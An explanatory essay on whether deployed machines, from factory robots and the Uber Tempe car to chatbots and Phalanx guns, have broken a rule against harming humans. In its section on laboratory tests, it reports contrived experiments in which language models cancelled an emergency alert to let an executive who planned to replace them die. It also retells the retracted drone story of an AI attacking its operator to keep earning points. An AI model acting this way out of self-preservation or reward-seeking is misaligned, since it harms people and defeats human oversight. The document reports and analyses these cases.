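# Has a deployed AI system broken a rule against harming humans? Weapons, autonomous decisions and the evidence

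## What the First Law says and three ways to break it

The First Law of Robotics is a rule from science fiction that forbids robots to harm people. The American writer Isaac Asimov published it in a 1942 short story, and people who write about artificial intelligence and weapons still use it as a standard. They ask whether any machine in real use has broken it.

Sources disagree on whether a deployed AI system has broken a rule against harming humans. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that this has in effect already happened, since weapons now kill people without human intervention. International law, on this account, fails to capture such killings because it governs human decisions. The technology site Futurism claims that present-day AI is "completely flunking" all three of Asimov's laws. Singer (2009) objects in *Isaac Asimov's Laws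 of Robotics Are Wrong* that the laws are a plot device, that nobody can build them into a machine, and that armies buy armed robots to hurt people. If Singer is right, no machine has broken the First Law, because it has never applied to one.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "break", which can mean at least three things.

### The law and the machines it does not govern

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers stranded on Mercury recite the rules built into their robots. The First Law has two clauses. The injury clause reads "a robot may not injure a human being". The inaction clause adds that a robot may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires them to protect their own existence, except where that conflicts with the First or Second.

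The ranking of the laws matters as much as their wording, because it requires a robot to refuse an order to shoot someone. Sinha (2026), in a newspaper column on autonomous weapons, emphasizes that Asimov's laws put human safety before command. A weapon is designed to do the opposite, injuring people when someone orders it to or has set it up in advance to do so.

Asimov mostly wrote about the laws going wrong, and engineers have rarely tried to use them. In *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots*, Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) report "few if any efforts to implement the laws", although they think roboticists generally hold to the principle of doing no harm. Singer quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot is named after Asimov's book, as saying that his robots do not follow the laws because he cannot build the laws into them.

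### Three senses of "violate"

Suppose a depot has a motorised gate, and one night the gate comes down on a watchman and breaks his arm.

In the simplest version, the gate runs on a timer and has no sensors. It has caused an injury that the First Law would have forbidden, had the law applied to it. This is a *forbidden outcome*. Causing one is a real sense of "violate", and it is what people have in mind when they compare a machine with Asimov's wording and find that it fails. But this sense is very easy to satisfy. A land mine violates the First Law in this sense whenever it wounds someone, and so does a lawnmower that cuts off someone's toe.

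Now suppose the gate has a camera and a program that stops the motor whenever a person stands underneath. Rain gets on the lens, the program classifies the watchman as a shadow, and the gate comes down as before. The injury is the same, but this time it is a *breach of a built-in rule*, because the designers had built the machine to prevent it. Nobody would say that the gate chose to hit him, because its controller never registered that a man was there.

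In a third version the camera works. The controller identifies the watchman, predicts that the gate will strike him, compares closing with waiting, and closes the gate because a lorry is due. If the machine itself decided on the harm and could have decided otherwise, this is a *breach by choice*. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can decide anything in this sense, but their dispute is at least about cases like this one. Asimov saw that knowledge matters too. In his later novel *The Naked Sun*, a detective points out that a robot could poison someone without knowing what it was putting in the food, and he rewrites the law to cover only harm the robot knows about.

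An injury can be a breach in one of these senses and not in another. If the third gate had no safety program but still weighed its options, the injury might still be a breach by choice, although the machine would have no rule of its own to break. If the depot's owner bolts a gun to the gate, sets it to shoot anything shaped like a person, and it shoots the watchman, the outcome is forbidden, but the machine has worked as its owner intended and has broken no built-in rule. If an enemy of the watchman sees him on the camera and closes the gate on him by remote control, the outcome is also forbidden, since one of Asimov's robots would have refused, but a person made the decision and used the gate as a weapon.

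It can be hard to tell whether a machine has a rule against harm and what that rule covers. The roboticist Robin Murphy, in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was only avoiding sources of heat. If it had run into someone in a well-insulated coat, the outcome would have been one the First Law forbids, but the robot would not have broken a rule about people, because it had none. In an Asimov plot that Singer retells, robots do have the First Law and obey it, but under a definition of "human" that covers only one group, and they commit genocide against everyone else.

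The Asimov Box, which Glaser and colleagues are developing at Princeton, gives some idea of what a real built-in rule might look like. It is meant for robots that run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The model turns a user's instruction into commands for the robot's motors, and a separate unit checks those commands against a set of rules before they reach the motors. This unit does not receive the user's words, so the user cannot persuade it to approve a command. In the team's demonstration, the robot is told to put a metal cube, which may be aluminium or uranium, into a shipping container. Where the system is uncertain, it can run a physical test with a scale or a Geiger counter, and it drops any action that is unsafe or that it cannot verify. If such a robot loaded the uranium anyway, one could identify exactly which rule had failed, which is not possible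 with most machines.

### An attempt to make the law computable

Even with the box, people must write the rules. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had tackled that problem three decades earlier in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994). They ask how to formalise "harm", how a machine can avoid harmful actions without impossible amounts of computation, what it should do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a human from harming herself. In one of their deliberately mundane examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files.

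They worked with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal, and they added two kinds of constraint. The stronger one, `dont-disturb`, names a condition $C$ that the machine must never make false. Write $W_0$ for a description of the world at the start, $W_j$ for the world after the $j$-th action, and $C\theta$ for the condition applied to particular things, such as this file or that person. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step $j$ and every $\theta$,

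$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

where $\models$ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. Wherever the condition held at the start, it has to hold after every single action.

Take the condition that every file is either copied to tape or still on the disk. The planner, looking for disk space, considers deleting a paper that has no copy on tape. The condition holds at the start, because the paper is on the disk, and deletion would make it false, because the paper would then be in neither place. Weld and Etzioni allow it four responses to a threat of this kind:

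- **Disavow:** the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing and may go ahead.
- **Confront:** the effect follows only in certain circumstances, so the planner makes sure that those circumstances do not arise.
- **Evade:** the planner adds a step after which the effect no longer violates the condition.
- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another route to the goal.

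The planner cannot disavow, because the paper exists, and it cannot confront, because deletion always removes the file. It can only evade, by copying the file to tape before deleting it, or refuse. If every way of reaching the goal breaks the condition, the planner leaves the human's order unfulfilled, just as the First Law overrides the Second.

The weaker constraint, `restore`, covers tidiness. A condition may lapse while the machine works, but it must hold again after the last action, $W_n$, unless the goal $G$ itself rules it out:

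$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta$$

A program that decompresses old mail to search it should compress it again afterwards, but following orders takes priority over cleaning up. The planner first finds a safe plan, then adds whatever clean-up steps it can and abandons any that prove impossible.

Checking one action against one constraint takes little computation, which Weld and Etzioni count as a success. But they do not define harm, so a person has to supply the condition, and the obvious candidates work badly. If $C$ is "this person is uninjured", the formula protects only people who were uninjured at the start, so the planner could break the other arm of someone who already has a broken arm without violating the constraint. Weld and Etzioni chose this feature deliberately because it stops constraints from contradicting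 one another. Their own example is a file that is already readable, which the machine need not protect. Listing every kind and degree of injury could patch the condition, but someone would have to write that list.

They also considered other routes. A numerical score for every state of the world would let the planner compare a scratch with a broken leg, but it might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. They judged that requiring a proof that each action is harmless is computationally intractable. Hand-built reflexes would have to be redone for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Even a well-behaved machine consumes resources, and at some point waste becomes a harm, but they had no easy way to say where that point lies.

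All of this depends on three assumptions: that the machine has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a fully predictable effect. The gate with rain on its lens does not meet the first, and no battlefield meets any of them. Weld and Etzioni do not claim to have found the "right" formalisation, and they call weakening these assumptions the most important open problem.

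Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI* (2017) reports Etzioni's later and quite different version of the first rule, which requires an AI system to be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator. This avoids the need to define harm in code, but it also gives up the absolute prohibition on harming humans. The laws of war let soldiers kill enemy combatants, so a weapon that killed them within those laws would satisfy Etzioni's rule but break Asimov's.

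### The inaction clause taken literally

The constraints so far cover only what the machine does. The inaction clause requires far more, and the plot of *Runaround* depends on it. A robot called Speedy is circling a pool of selenium, stuck at the distance where a casually worded order to fetch the metal exactly balances an unusually strong drive for self-preservation. One of the engineers, Powell, breaks the deadlock by walking out into heat that will kill him. Speedy comes to rescue him, and so does an older robot that must not move without a rider. The older robot keeps coming after Powell orders it to stop, because the clause overrides a direct order even from the person it protects.

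Outside fiction, a machine under the full First Law could not stand by while someone smoked or climbed a ladder in the wind. Asimov explored this problem in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where robots keep dragging people out of radiation that is harmless in short doses, and ruin themselves in the process. The makers remove the inaction clause from some of the robots, but one of these could then let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing it can catch the weight in time, and not catch it.

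Weld and Etzioni call a machine "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves, and they see a primitive form of this in the confirmation message that appears before all your files are deleted. They doubt that vigilance extends much further. The machine lacks information about other people's goals, so its protective actions may undo work they wanted done. They expect users to find it extremely annoying. In a world it cannot fully observe, the machine might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could perhaps prevent.

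The two clauses can also conflict. If a gun could save a victim by shooting the attacker, it breaks the injury clause by firing and the inaction clause by holding fire. Under a literal reading of the full law, every machine that could have helped someone and did not has also broken it, which would make the answer to the opening question a trivial yes. The question is worth asking mainly about the injury clause, and about inaction only where a machine was specifically meant to protect someone.

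### From sensing to firing

Whether an injury from a weapon was the machine's doing depends on who did what before the shot. A person chooses where to put the weapon and when to switch it on, well before a sensor (camera, radar, heat detector) picks up a signal. Software then separates an object from the background and compares it with a target profile, the description of what the weapon should strike. A person or the machine selects the object as the target, and the weapon aims and fires. Definitions of autonomous weapons differ, but many depend on who controls these last two steps, selecting the target and firing. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* (2025) quotes the US Defense Department's definition, which is based on whether a weapon can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention.

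Human Rights Watch (2012) sorts robotic weapons by where a person stands in this chain. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon applies force only on a human command, as when a guard watching the picture from the gun on the depot gate presses a button for each shot. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can select and strike targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it, as when the gun will fire in ten seconds unless the guard stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and strikes targets without any human input, as when the guard has switched the gun on and gone home.

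The watchman's injury is a forbidden outcome in all three arrangements. The guard's position matters for breach by choice, because a guard who looked at the picture and pressed the button made the decision himself. But the gun does not necessarily make the decision when he goes home. A land mine also explodes without anyone approving the particular blast, and nothing inside it could have decided otherwise.

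## Machines built not to hurt people that have hurt them

Makers of civilian machines, unlike makers of weapons, usually try to prevent injuries, but their safeguards sometimes fail. Whether such an injury breaks a built-in rule depends on what safeguards the machine had, and the machines in the oldest cases had very few.

### Factory robots that could not sense people

The first person known to have died in a robot accident was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. On 25 January 1979, a one-ton robot that fetched parts from storage was running slowly. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, Williams reportedly climbed into the storage rack to get the parts himself. The robot's arm struck him in the head. It then kept working for 30 minutes, according to the headline of IBTimes UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed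 a Man then Kept Working Over Him*. If that is right, the control system did not detect a man in the rack before or after the blow.

Williams's family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* recounts their claim that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the company to pay them $10 million. A rule against harming humans would forbid Williams's death, but a robot that cannot detect people and has no instructions about them has no such rule to break.

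Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died in 1981 beside a robot surrounded by a fence that cut the power when its gate was opened. According to press accounts of the official investigation, Urada climbed over the fence and accidentally switched the robot on, and its arm pinned him against another machine. The safety circuit did not malfunction, but it could detect only an open gate, not a person inside the fence. Like the robot that avoided heat and so appeared to avoid people, it protected workers only as long as they behaved the way its designers expected.

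A machine can break a rule against hitting people only if it has some way of detecting them and some instruction to avoid them, as self-driving cars do.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

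The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software predicted an object's path partly from its type (a vehicle in a lane will probably continue along the lane) and partly from its past movement. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of that object's past movement, and it reclassified Herzberg repeatedly.

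| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
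| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; no room left to steer around her; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

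At 1.2 seconds the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the safety driver took over. It did not alert her when this delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

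Some rough arithmetic shows how much each of these choices mattered. A car braking steadily from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and had about 22 metres left. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s² it needed about 27 metres. The Tempe police determined that this car on this road could manage 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Braking as hard as physically possible might therefore just have stopped it, although the formula ignores the moment that brakes take to engage. Uber's limit on the build-up made even 7 m/s² unreachable, since at 5 m/s³ the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to get there. By the end of the suppressed second it had less than four metres left.

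The prediction errors probably contributed more to the crash than the suppressed braking did. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car still had about 50 metres. Braking that built up to around 5 m/s², within Uber's limits, would have been roughly enough to stop it. But the software had just discarded the record of her movement across the road, and it predicted that she would stay where she was.

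The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

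Whether the car broke a built-in rule depends on whether the software is judged by its purpose or by its code. It was supposed to change course or brake when another object's predicted path crossed the car's own, but the car hit a person it had been tracking for more than five seconds. Judged by purpose, this was a breach of the same kind as the gate with rain on its lens. However, the software did what its programmers had written, and the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The last 1.2 seconds are especially hard to call a breach, because the software was following an exception that Uber had written into the rule. The term fits the prediction errors better, since nobody at Uber intended the software to treat a woman walking across the road as a series of new, stationary objects.

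It is much harder to argue that the software broke the rule by choice. It never identified Herzberg as a person, so it could not have weighed her life against anything. People at Uber did weigh the danger of a collision against the danger of needless hard braking, but months before the crash and without any particular pedestrian in mind.

In weapons terminology, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was "on the loop". Police determined that she had been watching an episode of *The Voice* while operating the car, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time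 to react. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop paying attention, which is closely related to automation bias. Uber's software left most emergencies to the driver, so avoiding hitting people depended partly on someone whose attention Uber had good reason to expect would lapse. Vasquez's failure explains why nobody caught the software's error, but it does not make the error her decision, as steering at Herzberg would have been.

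After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only soften an impact.

### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Commercial robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved cars from Waymo, Google's robotaxi company. In San Francisco in January 2025, a collision between several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killed a person and an animal. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in Dallas. Police said another car struck him first and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing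 him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Los Angeles Times reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes. If so, these deaths are not breaches of a built-in rule, and they are probably not forbidden outcomes either, because the injury clause covers only harm that the machine causes. Another case, in which a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica at around 6 mph, fits the injury clause more closely.

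Tesla's cars are harder to classify because many of them still have human drivers. A 76-year-old Texas woman died in June 2026 after a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, crashed into her home. *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home* (Popa, 2026) reports that federal regulators were launching a special investigation. What the car sensed and what the driver did would both matter, as they did in Tempe. *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (UA.News) reports that the Cybercab had four crashes in driverless service in its first two months of public rides, all minor and without injuries. Four more happened with a test driver aboard, including two with minor injuries, and Tesla has kept the descriptions confidential.

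The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Waymo claims its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it would expect human drivers to have had 11 serious-injury crashes. Researchers caution that these figures come from the limited areas and mild weather in which the cars operate. A low crash rate also cannot show that a car has never broken its rule, because the First Law makes no exception for machines that injure people less often than human drivers do.

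Caution can also cause crashes. Weld and Etzioni's planner could always refuse a dangerous action, and a driverless car's nearest equivalent is to stop. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles went around it safely, but an SUV trying to get past hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the pickup's passengers complained of back pain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes the incident in a review of 78 of the company's more serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

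A crash on 8 May 2026 looks more like a breach. Police officers were directing traffic by hand, and a Waymo stopped when one signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. This account comes from a recall filing summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The crash closely resembles the one in Tempe because in both cases the software had relevant information but did not keep using it, although the mechanism may differ.

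A second recall on the same day concerned cars that had entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported 11 such incidents in October and November 2026 and said that none caused a collision or injury. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless took the company's cars off the state's freeways. The cars had broken safety rules but hurt nobody, so these incidents did not break a rule against harming humans.

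### Deaths after chatbot conversations

It is harder to say where the rule is in a language model. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Its developer then trains it further, for example by rewarding answers that direct a suicidal user to help and penalising answers that encourage self-harm. This training gives the model a tendency, not an explicit condition to check like Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb`, and the tendency can weaken in circumstances that the training did not cover well. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Still, a model trained not to harm people can breach a built-in rule, and several families have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT has done something of this kind.

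Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him, and eventually convinced him that she was trying to kill him. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in a California state court, where a judge has consolidated the case with a dozen others. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss his estate's suit, arguing that it duplicated the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He found the two cases different enough to continue side by side, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

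In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide that April, filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI in San Francisco. According to the family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies until January, when he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over three months the conversations moved on to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, although ChatGPT had access to his age. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. The family says police investigators identified his prolonged philosophical exchanges with the chatbot as a contributing factor. This would be the closest thing to an independent finding in the case, but so far the only source for it is the family.

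The announcement by Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing the family, covers two further suits by people who say ChatGPT harmed their mental health. The claims in the three cases include negligence, product liability, manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

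Other families have brought similar claims. In a suit covered by CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In another, covered by Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

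In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle a Florida mother's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

### Words and silence as harm

A chatbot can break the injury clause only if injury doesn't require physical contact. Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941) includes injuries of this kind. In it, a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as injuries, so it tells people whatever they want to hear, and its lies do more damage than the truth would have. Courts have also sometimes held people responsible for deaths they caused with words. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter after she told her boyfriend to go back to a suicide attempt he had broken off.

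The main objection is that another person acts between the chatbot's words and the death. Soelberg killed his mother, and even if everything in the lawsuits is true, ChatGPT only helped persuade him he had a reason to. This objection has less force in the epilepsy case. If the patient followed the schedule because she believed it was safe, nobody meant any harm, and the chatbot's answer worked like a wrong label on a pill bottle.

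A built-in rule can forbid the words themselves, so it matters less whether words count as injury. OpenAI's published specification forbids its models to encourage self-harm. If ChatGPT encouraged a boy to die, it broke that rule, whatever else contributed to his death. Causation still matters for deciding whether there was a forbidden outcome. The transcripts are therefore better evidence that ChatGPT broke a rule than that it caused a death. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose the excerpts in a complaint, however, so a fair judgement needs the whole conversation.

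The Habib family also complains about what ChatGPT did not do. "ChatGPT had twenty-three days to warn a mother, but it never did," the boy's mother said. Her complaint closely matches the inaction clause, but it matters who could have acted. ChatGPT could have urged the boy, within the conversation, to talk to someone. Warning his mother would have required a separate alert system, and according to the lawsuit, OpenAI had the technical means to flag dangerous conversations. If OpenAI had built such an alert for an account like his and it failed to go off, the machine broke a built-in rule through inaction. If the company never built one, the omission was its own, much as the missing safety mechanisms on the Ford robot were the manufacturer's.

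An alert of this kind also needs a threshold, which involves the same trade-off as Uber's brakes. Making the alert more sensitive would miss fewer teenagers who are in danger, but it would also report many who are only reading bleak philosophy.

### Laboratory tests and the Air Force drone story

Two widely repeated examples of AI systems harming people do not involve deployed systems. One comes from 2025 experiments in which researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave language models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would summon help. Most of the models tested cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers described the scenario as extremely contrived and said they knew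 of no such behaviour in real deployments.

This test comes closer than anything in Tempe to a machine choosing to break the rule, because the models received a description of a person in danger and had an obvious alternative. But it is weak evidence about real use. The executive did not exist, so nobody was harmed, and a model may behave differently if it treats the situation as a story. The test can still show that training against harm fails in some situations that researchers construct.

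The other example comes from a thought experiment about a drone. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, presented it as a simulation at a conference in London in May 2023. In his account, an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. The drone "killed" the operator because the operator kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send it orders. Many news outlets reported the story as a real test. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run the simulation, although he still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied running it.

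## Automatic defensive guns and the people they have hit

Navies have used guns that can fire without a human command since 1980, decades before Hamilton imagined his drone. The best known is Phalanx, an American close-in weapon system that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. It has also hit sailors, a battleship and an aircraft, all friendly. Phalanx is built to destroy things, so an accident with it raises different questions from a driverless car's crash: what its designers and crew had set it up to shoot at, and who, if anyone, ordered it to fire.

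### How Phalanx works

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on a fast swivelling mount, with its own radar in a white dome above the barrels and its own computer. It needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after damage to other systems. The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the functions it performs automatically, from search and threat evaluation to firing, kill assessment and ceasing fire. In automatic mode, an engagement goes roughly like this:

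1. A search antenna scans around the ship and measures each object's bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude.
2. The computer discards any object that is moving away. It checks whether the others are heading for the ship, or could still turn and hit it, and whether their speed lies between a minimum and a maximum.
3. If an object passes these tests, the mount swings round to face it. At about 8 km, a second antenna with a narrower and more precise view starts tracking it.
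4. At about 2 km the gun opens fire, at up to 75 rounds a second in current versions.
5. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the stream of fire onto the target.
6. The computer assesses whether the rounds have destroyed the target and stops firing. The gun can then engage another object, or the same one again if it still passes the tests.

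The gun has to correct its aim because even tiny errors can make it miss at this range. If the barrels are off by a small angle $\theta$, in radians, the rounds miss a target at range $R$ by about $R\theta$. At 1,500 metres, an error of a thousandth of a radian (about a seventeenth of a degree) puts the rounds 1.5 metres wide of an Exocet anti-ship missile, which is only 35 centimetres across.

Phalanx chooses what to shoot at using the tests of speed and heading, which form its target profile and describe a missile with a handful of numbers. A friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at the right speed can match these numbers, and Phalanx has no equipment for exchanging identification signals with aircraft. The tests also don't account for what lies behind the target. The rounds are effective out to about 1.5 km but can travel 5.5 km, so those that miss may hit another ship.

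People make several choices before any of this starts. Phalanx can fire "either autonomously or under manual command", according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. In manual operation, the computer searches for and tracks targets, then recommends firing to an operator. The crew can adjust the minimum and maximum target speeds within limits set by the designers, and can block the gun from firing in certain directions. They can also order it to hold fire during an engagement. On the newer Block 1B version, operators can track and identify a target by sight before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from RTX, the gun's manufacturer.

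Leaving the gun off can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, apparently mistaking it for a legitimate target. The US Naval Institute's *Stark Report* recounts that the crew put the ship's Phalanx gun in standby mode at about the time the pilot was firing his second missile. The gun did not engage in standby, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

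### Seventeen seconds

Designers automated the firing step because missiles leave people so little time. A missile flying at a constant speed $v$ covers a distance $d$ in

$$t = \frac{d}{v}$$

so a missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 5 km away arrives in about 17 seconds. That speed is realistic. According to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a Silkworm missile that Iraq fired towards the battleship USS Missouri in 1991 flew at 605 knots, or 311 metres a second. Some newer missiles fly well above the speed of sound, and at 800 metres a second the same distance takes about six seconds.

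The gun can use only part of this time. Its rounds leave the barrels at about 1,100 metres a second, so, ignoring air resistance, the first rounds meet a missile 2 km away after $2000/(1100+v)$ seconds. The gun must also destroy the missile well before it arrives, because the wreckage keeps moving. Suppose it must do so at least 500 metres away.

| Event | Seconds to impact at 300 m/s | Seconds to impact at 800 m/s |
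|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile at 5 km | 16.7 | 6.3 |
| Gun opens fire at 2 km | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| First rounds reach the missile | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Missile is 500 metres away | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Against the slower missile, the gun can fire usefully for about four and a half seconds, or roughly 340 rounds, before any further rounds would arrive too late. If it waits four seconds for an operator to read the recommendation, check it and press a button, the missile is 800 metres away when the gun starts firing, and the first rounds meet it at about 630 metres. Only about 40 rounds can then reach it before the 500-metre mark. With the same delay, the faster missile would hit the ship before the gun fired.

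An operator who watches the track from the beginning has more time to decide. A slow missile takes ten seconds to get from 5 km to 2 km, which is enough to recognise an obvious mistake and hold fire. These times are therefore a strong reason to use automatic fire when an attack is likely, especially by several missiles at once, but a much weaker reason to leave the gun in automatic mode during an exercise with friendly ships and aircraft nearby.

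In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship in the Red Sea. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds. Wreckage can also be dangerous. In February 1983 the frigate USS Antrim was practising with Phalanx off the American east coast and hit a target drone at close range. Debris bounced off the sea into the ship and started a fire, and a civilian instructor on board died. Phalanx had hit its intended target, but the outcome was still one that a rule against harming humans forbids.

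### Goalkeeper, C-RAM, Trophy and Iron Dome

The US Navy calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon system that can perform every step from search to kill assessment by itself. That claim is doubtful, since the Dutch Goalkeeper, a heavier, seven-barrelled 30 mm gun also designed in the 1970s, does much the same. Once the crew switches Goalkeeper on, it can run the entire process automatically while they supervise it and intervene if something looks wrong.

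In 2005, the US Army began mounting Phalanx on trailers to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. This version is part of a programme called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). Stray rounds would be more dangerous over Baghdad than over the open sea, so the gun fires shells that explode in the air if they miss. Crews also had to keep it from shooting at the many helicopters around the bases, which gave them a more active role than a ship's crew might have during a missile attack.

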